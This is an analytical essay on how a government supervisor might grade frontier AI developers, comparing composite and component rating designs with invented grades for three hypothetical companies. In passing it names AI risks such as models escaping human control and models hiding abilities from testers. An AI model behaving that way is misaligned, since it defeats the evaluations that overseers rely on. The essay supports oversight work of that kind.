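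Bank examiners can demand records and interview staff. An AI supervisor with similar powers could assess several things that outside raters cannot. The most important is the security of model weights, on which many other safeguards depend. The Future of Life Institute does not grade this security because companies rarely disclose how they protect the weights or what they spend on doing so.

A supervisor could also examine models before release. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing of the model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". An examiner could ask for access before such use begins. Companies' internal records would be useful too, since no public document would have revealed the January break-in that Anthropic later found in its transcripts.

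Some official bodies already test models, but they depend on the developer's cooperation. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in the model's safeguards against cyberattacks, and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. The institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account. A supervisor with the power to delay a release until tests were finished could check such a claim first.

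Examination powers would help most with questions of fact about the company. Outside raters mark OpenAI down because its leaders can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and an examiner could read the minutes to find out whether they ever have. The powers would be least useful for questions that the developer cannot answer either, such as whether a model hides abilities from its testers.

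## Rating designs tested on three example AI developers

Several authors want governments to supervise AI developers much as they supervise banks. They describe the powers examiners would need, but most do not say how examiners would grade a developer.

### Proposals for bank-style supervision

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills defines supervision by two powers. Officials can obtain a company's private information outside any formal investigation, and they can use their own judgment about when and how to act on it. A law would forbid companies from training very large models unless they submitted to supervision. Supervisors would start by collecting regular reports and spreading good safety practices among developers. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

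*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, builds on this idea and recommends a permanent team for each developer. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. The essay counts three to six American companies at the frontier of AI, so teams of that size would total 45 to 120 people.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), sets out a more detailed plan. The plan would cover any company that had started to train a model with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Government testers would evaluate the company's models, and a separate team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's teams at the largest banks, would examine its safety practices. The examiners would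 assess five kinds of risk separately: weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and models that escape human control. For each, they would decide whether the developer follows its own published safety framework and whether the framework meets a federal minimum.

Thomas (2026) proposes giving most of this work to a private body in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under the supervision of a government agency. Its AI equivalent would audit developers and require each model to pass a set of safety tests. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), the Trump administration was considering such a body in September.

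None of these four texts specifies a rating scale or a rule for combining grades. Other authors have proposed parts of a rating system. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) has six grades and seven criteria, but it grades a company's written framework, not the company. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a certificate, which a developer either has or lacks. Private bodies would issue it to developers that volunteered, and the law would then protect those developers from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, would calculate three figures for each model by formula and base its safety requirements on them.

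### Three invented developers

Suppose a supervisor grades three developers in five areas, using the four grades of the LFI system, numbered from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). A 2 is a pass with material weaknesses to fix, and a 3 or a 4 is a fail.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Misaligned behaviour | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Internal governance | 2 | 2 | 1 |
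| Incident response | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| **Average** | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| **Worst grade** | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| **"Well managed" test, extended to five areas** | Pass | Pass | Fail |

C has the best average but also the worst single grade. B has the worst average but ranks first under the worst-component rule. Under the Federal Reserve's current "well managed" test, which allows one 3 and no 4, A and B pass and C fails. The test becomes stricter as the number of areas grows. With three areas, 20 of the 64 possible combinations of grades pass (31%), but with five, only 112 of 1,024 do (11%).

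C's lead also depends on which numbers stand for the grades, and any of the three developers can come first with the same grades. If the numbers are 1, 2, 6 and 7, the averages are 2.4 for A, 2.0 for B and 2.2 for C, so B leads. If they are 1, 2, 3 and 10, the averages are 1.8 for A, 2.0 for B and 2.8 for C, so A leads.

### A composite set by judgment

Examiners who set a composite by judgment, as in CAMELS, would consider how the grades affect one another. A's 3 for security makes its 1 for misuse less reassuring, because stolen weights would run without A's safeguards. An examiner might therefore give A a composite of 3. B has no failing grade but has material weaknesses in all five areas. If these weaknesses share one cause, such as a shortage of safety staff, B might deserve a 3 as well. C would probably get a 3 or a 4. If its 4 were for security instead of incident response, its average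 would still be 1.6, but an examiner would have much less confidence in its good grade for misuse.

The supervisor would have a written record of this reasoning, which would help new teams when they took over. The developer would learn how worried the examiners were, but would still need the component grades to know what to fix. If the supervisor published the composite, the public would see one simple grade but couldn't check it.

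A developer that wanted a better composite rating would have good reason to try to influence its examiners. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* distinguishes examiners who hope for a well-paid job at the company from those who come to share its outlook. Both dangers seem large in AI, where Thomas estimates that a high-quality engineer earns roughly $1 million a year. The essay repeats several remedies that Wills collected from other industries, such as moving examiners to a different company at least every five years and making them wait several years before joining a company they supervised.

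Even honest examiners may be wrong, and their mistakes would be hard to detect. If one examiner gives A a 2 and another gives it a 3, there is no record of past AI catastrophes to show whose judgment is better. The supervisor could have two teams set the composite separately and explain any difference. ARI proposes something similar for examinations. If accredited private examiners were available, two would assess a developer in each area, and a marked difference between them would prompt a review. Using two teams would be affordable with so few developers, but it would test only whether the examiners agree, and two teams with the same training could make the same mistake.

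The case for this design depends on whether the main dangers come from combinations of weaknesses that nobody can list in advance, and whether the government can hire examiners able to recognise those combinations.

### A composite set by formula

A formula removes examiners' discretion only at the last step, since they still grade the five areas. The supervisor learns nothing new from the result, but the developer can see exactly how to improve its score. In a simple average, improving any area by one grade improves the score by 0.2. C therefore gains as much by improving its incident response from a 4 to a 3 as B does by improving its governance from a 2 to a 1, and each company will tend to make whichever improvement is cheapest.

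Different weights could correct this, but somebody would have to choose them. If incident response has a weight of *w* and the other four areas share the rest equally, the averages are

C: 1 + 3*w*  
A: 2 − *w*

so C leads A only while *w* is below 25%, and there is no record of catastrophes from which to estimate *w*.

A developer could also try to influence the numbers that go into a formula. Mehta treats this as the most important way in which the scheme could fail. One of its three figures measures how much damage a misaligned model could do:

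effective computing power used in training × autonomy × reach.

Autonomy and reach are each measured from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used models in the industry. A model with 100 units of computing power, an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.4 scores 20. If its developer successfully argues that autonomy should be 0.4 and reach 0.3, the score drops to 12, although the model is the same. Banks have lowered their own estimates of risk in much the same way. International rules now stop a bank's estimate from falling below 72.5% of the figure under a standard method, and a similar floor would make the model's score 14.5 instead of 12. Mehta proposes standard tables for the two factors, publication of both the developer's score and the standard one, and outside audits.

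Another of Mehta's figures adds up the hours that experts have spent attacking the model to find weaknesses. An hour with full access to the model has a weight of 1, and an hour with only an ordinary customer's access has a weight of 0.2, though Mehta says these weights are only illustrative. If the testers were equally independent, 1,000 hours with customer access would count the same as 200 hours with full access. A developer might buy whichever is cheaper, so Mehta also wants to discount hours that repeat earlier tests.

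Mehta concedes that such figures could look rigorous without the conditions that make them work in banking, and so create false assurance, but replies that they are a first attempt at measurement, which exercises with simulated incidents should test and correct. That justifies collecting the figures, but it is a weak reason to base any decision on them yet. A formula would be much more attractive if its inputs were hard to manipulate and enough incidents had occurred to estimate the weights. It also has an advantage for anyone who trusts calculations more than examiners' judgment, because a developer can check the result and show that the supervisor made a mistake.

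### Component grades and no rule

If the supervisor gave only component grades, A's directors would see that they had to improve security, and C's would see that they had to improve incident response. The supervisor would also avoid claiming, without support, that one developer was safer overall. *Strategies for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Conti-Brown, Werbach and Coglianese, 2025) calls the extreme variety of AI tools, uses and harms the fundamental challenge in regulating AI risk. The more that variety matters, the weaker the case for combining the grades.

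If the supervisor published the grades, the public would see each weakness, but developers would also choose which grades to advertise. C could truthfully say that it had top grades in four areas out of five. During an examination, a developer could argue about which grade a fault should affect. If A already had a 3 for security, it would prefer examiners to treat a careless employee's access to the weights as another security problem and not lower its governance grade too.

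The supervisor would still have to decide whether C may release its next model, and without a rule nobody could predict the decision. A developer with five grades and no rule would be in much the same position as some developers in the United States have been in recently, although no component grades were involved there. Thomas recounts that the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model, and that the government lifted the restriction after informal negotiations. ARI complained in August that the government was regularly blocking releases on unspecified criteria.

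One reply is Wills's argument for discretion: many of the worst risks are still speculative, and supervisors can learn about the industry before they impose rigid rules. A supervisor might reasonably spend its first year giving component grades with no automatic consequences, and write rules once it knew which weaknesses tend to occur together. This argument is more persuasive if little depends on the grades during that year than if a dangerous model may be ready for release.

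### Component grades with a rule for each decision

The supervisor could instead keep the five grades separate and state in advance which of them matter for each decision. The rules below are invented, and a real supervisor might choose others. A "pass" is a 1 or a 2.

| Decision | Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send specialist examiners | Any area with a failing grade | Security | None | Incident response |
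| Allow release of a model | Passes for misuse, misaligned behaviour and incident response | Yes | Yes | No |
| Allow training of a more capable model | Passes for misaligned behaviour, security, governance and incident response | No | Yes | No |

Under these rules, A can release a model but cannot train a more dangerous one. Blocking the release would do little about A's weakness, because a thief can steal the weights from A's computers whether or not the public has access to the model. But if A trained a more capable model, a theft could do more harm. The extended "well managed" test cannot separate release from training, because it gives A one "yes" for everything.

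The supervisor and the developer would both know which repair would lead to which permission. If the supervisor published its decisions and rules, outsiders could also check whether it treated developers alike.

Developers would concentrate on the grades that blocked their next plan. They might also get around a block by calling a new model an update, or by keeping the model for their own staff if the rule covered only public release. ARI and Thomas both close the second gap by applying their requirements to models that only the developer uses. More generally, the LessWrong essay argues that the more predictable a reporting system is, the more easily companies can satisfy it without becoming safer. It proposes letting supervisors demand any information they consider relevant, including information that no form requires.

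B shows a more serious defect. It has material weaknesses in all five areas but gets permission for everything, because each rule only checks for failing grades. The supervisor could limit the number of 2s, but would need another rule for the next combination it hadn't foreseen. Emergency powers would partly address this. Under ARI's plan, senior officials could immediately halt development, internal use or release if they saw a danger that the standards had missed. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Such a power would help with B only if somebody noticed the danger in time, and a composite set by judgment depends on the same thing.

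This design works best when the supervisor makes only a few kinds of decision and knows which areas matter for each. It also needs passing grades to be reliable. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's plan for federal regulation specifies its measurement methods and thresholds far less fully than its other parts, even though those parts depend on them.

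### Rating the company or each model

All four designs grade a company, but some risks vary between its models. Security, governance and incident response depend mostly on the company, while misuse and misaligned behaviour depend heavily on the model. A developer may deserve a 1 for misuse on a well-tested model and a 4 on a new one.

The supervisor then has to combine grades even within a single component. If a developer has nine harmless models with a 1 and one dangerous model with a 4, the average is

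(9 × 1 + 4) / 10 = 1.3.

The developer could improve this figure by releasing additional harmless models. Grading the developer by its worst model in use, inside or outside the company, would prevent that. It would also stop a developer from getting a good grade for its public models while its staff used a more dangerous one.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to aim regulation at large AI developers rather than at particular models or uses, though it did not propose this as the only way to regulate AI. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) also recommends a focus on companies, and suggests that some regulators might work permanently in the companies' offices. It still recommends that regulators and third parties test models for dangerous capabilities as well as audit how companies govern themselves. According to ARI, a supervisor needs both kinds of evidence because tests can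 show that a model crossed a danger threshold and the company did nothing, while an examination of the company can show that nobody ran the tests.

Mehta's scheme also applies to both models and companies. It calculates its three figures for each model, then places companies whose failure would damage the whole industry in a stricter tier, as international bank rules do with the most important banks.

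A supervisor could therefore grade security, governance and incident response once for the company, and misuse and misaligned behaviour separately for each important model. The main drawback is the extra work. A developer with four important models would have 11 grades (3 + 4 × 2) instead of five, and each new important model would add two more. But the company-wide grades would not need to change with each release, and examiners could spend most of their time on the newest model.

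### Matching designs to uses

A bank's overall rating affects its supervision, its permitted activities and the capital it must hold, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Regulators Propose Reshaping Secret Bank Ratings Process* (2026). Based on the three example developers, different uses of a rating seem to need different information.

| Use | Composite by judgment | Composite by formula | Components only | Components with rules |
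|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directing examiners | May reveal bad combinations | An average sends them to C last | Enough for a few developers | Helps if specialists are scarce |
| Permitting a release | Flexible but hard to predict | An average favours C | Leaves the decision open | Fits best |
| Informing the public | Easy to read, hard to check | Easy to read, can hide a failure | Shows failures, may help attackers | Can explain each decision |
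| Pricing insurance | Too coarse | Fits if there are data on losses | Useful as raw material | Can set minimum conditions |

#### Directing examiners

Six AI developers with five grades each would have only 30 grades in total. A chief examiner could read them all in a few minutes and see that developer A needs security specialists, so a ranking would save little time. The supervisor could also run horizontal reviews, for example of how quickly each developer notices a break-in.

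The number of developers may grow. The LessWrong essay notes that capabilities have become cheaper to reproduce over time, and ARI expects the law to cover more developers as AI advances. With 60 developers, a rough composite might help decide whom to visit first. A simple average would still be a bad choice, since it would put C last.

#### Permitting a release

A release decision concerns a particular model, so the supervisor should start with that model's own test results. The company's grades matter where the model's safety depends on the company. Good test results offer little assurance if the developer would take weeks to notice that criminals had found a way around its safeguards. A rule can require a passing grade for incident response as well as a passing test result, and C would fail such a rule because of its incident response grade. An average would let C's four good grades offset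 the failing one.

Thomas would have staff and developers settle most disputes by agreeing on remedies. Appeals would go first to the body's board, then to the supervising agency and finally to a federal court. A developer would find it much easier to argue before a judge that examiners had misapplied a stated rule than to prove that a composite of 3 should have been a 2.

#### Informing the public

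An overall grade is most useful to people who will read only one grade. But a supervisor would be putting its authority behind that grade, and an average would rank C best of the three despite its 4 in one area. The supervisor could publish the failing area beside the overall grade, so that readers would always see C's 4 with its overall result.

Publishing every component grade also creates a security risk that bank ratings mostly lack. Spies and criminals could see from a public 3 for security that A's weights were a good target. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that FINRA has never had to handle examination findings that were themselves national security assets. Leaving out the security grade would not protect A if the supervisor published a simple average of all five grades. A reader could multiply the average, 1.8, by five to get 9,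 then subtract the other four grades, which add up to 6, to find the missing 3.

Industry totals would not do much to hide a developer's rating either. When the Federal Reserve reports how many banks have poor ratings, each bank is one of many. If a supervisor reported that one of five AI developers had failed on security, journalists would soon be guessing which one. The supervisor might have to publish its permissions and refusals promptly but withhold security grades until the developer had fixed the problem.

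In all four designs, who pays for the grade also affects whether the public should believe it. The Council on Foreign Relations compares industry funding for an AI regulator to companies paying agencies to rate their debt, an arrangement that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

#### Pricing insurance

An insurer needs an estimate of losses in dollars. Suppose B has a 2% chance each year of an incident that costs its insurer $500 million. C prevents incidents better and has only a 1% chance, but because it responds so slowly, each incident costs $1.5 billion. The expected annual losses are

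B: 0.02 × $500 million = $10 million  
C: 0.01 × $1,500 million = $15 million

so C should pay more, despite its better average. No composite on a scale from 1 to 4 contains these figures. The component grades would help an insurer to estimate them, and the insurer could give each area a different weight for each type of policy.

Unlike the FDIC, an AI insurer would have no record of failures on which to base its prices. Mehta adds that AI has no market in which a developer's business partners continually reprice its risk, so insurers could not use market prices either.

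Liability law would also affect how much insurance developers needed. Under Ball's plan, a certified developer would have some protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse, so it would need less cover against them. ARI's plan would give no immunity for passing an examination, so a developer could pass every examination and still lose a lawsuit. Its insurer would therefore have more reason to study the component grades.
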